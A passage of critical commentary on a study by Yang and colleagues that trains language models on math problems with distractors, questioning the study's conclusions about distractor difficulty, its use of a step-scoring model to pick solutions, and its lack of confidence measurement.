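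Yang and colleagues conclude that the difficulty of distractors matters more than their variety, since training on the mixed set gave worse results than training on the hard one. That may be right, but training with few or medium distractors also lowered accuracy on clean problems by more than 12 points, which is hard to explain if models just learn more from harder distractors. Some of the differences could be chance variation between training runs.

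Yang and colleagues also trained a second model to score partial solutions, using examples with arithmetic mistakes and irrelevant steps, and used its scores to choose which solutions to continue. For the model trained on many distractors, this raised step accuracy from 18.6% to 24.2% on the longer distracted problems, but only from 78.0% to 79.5% on the shorter ones. The score of a finished solution could also serve as a measure of confidence that doesn't depend on the distracted model's own confidence estimates, but Yang and colleagues used the scores only to choose between solutions.

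Yang and colleagues measured reasoning accuracy but not confidence, so training on distractors could work like remedy A. The trained model still gets 22% of the shorter distracted problems wrong, and their results don't show whether it is less confident in those solutions.
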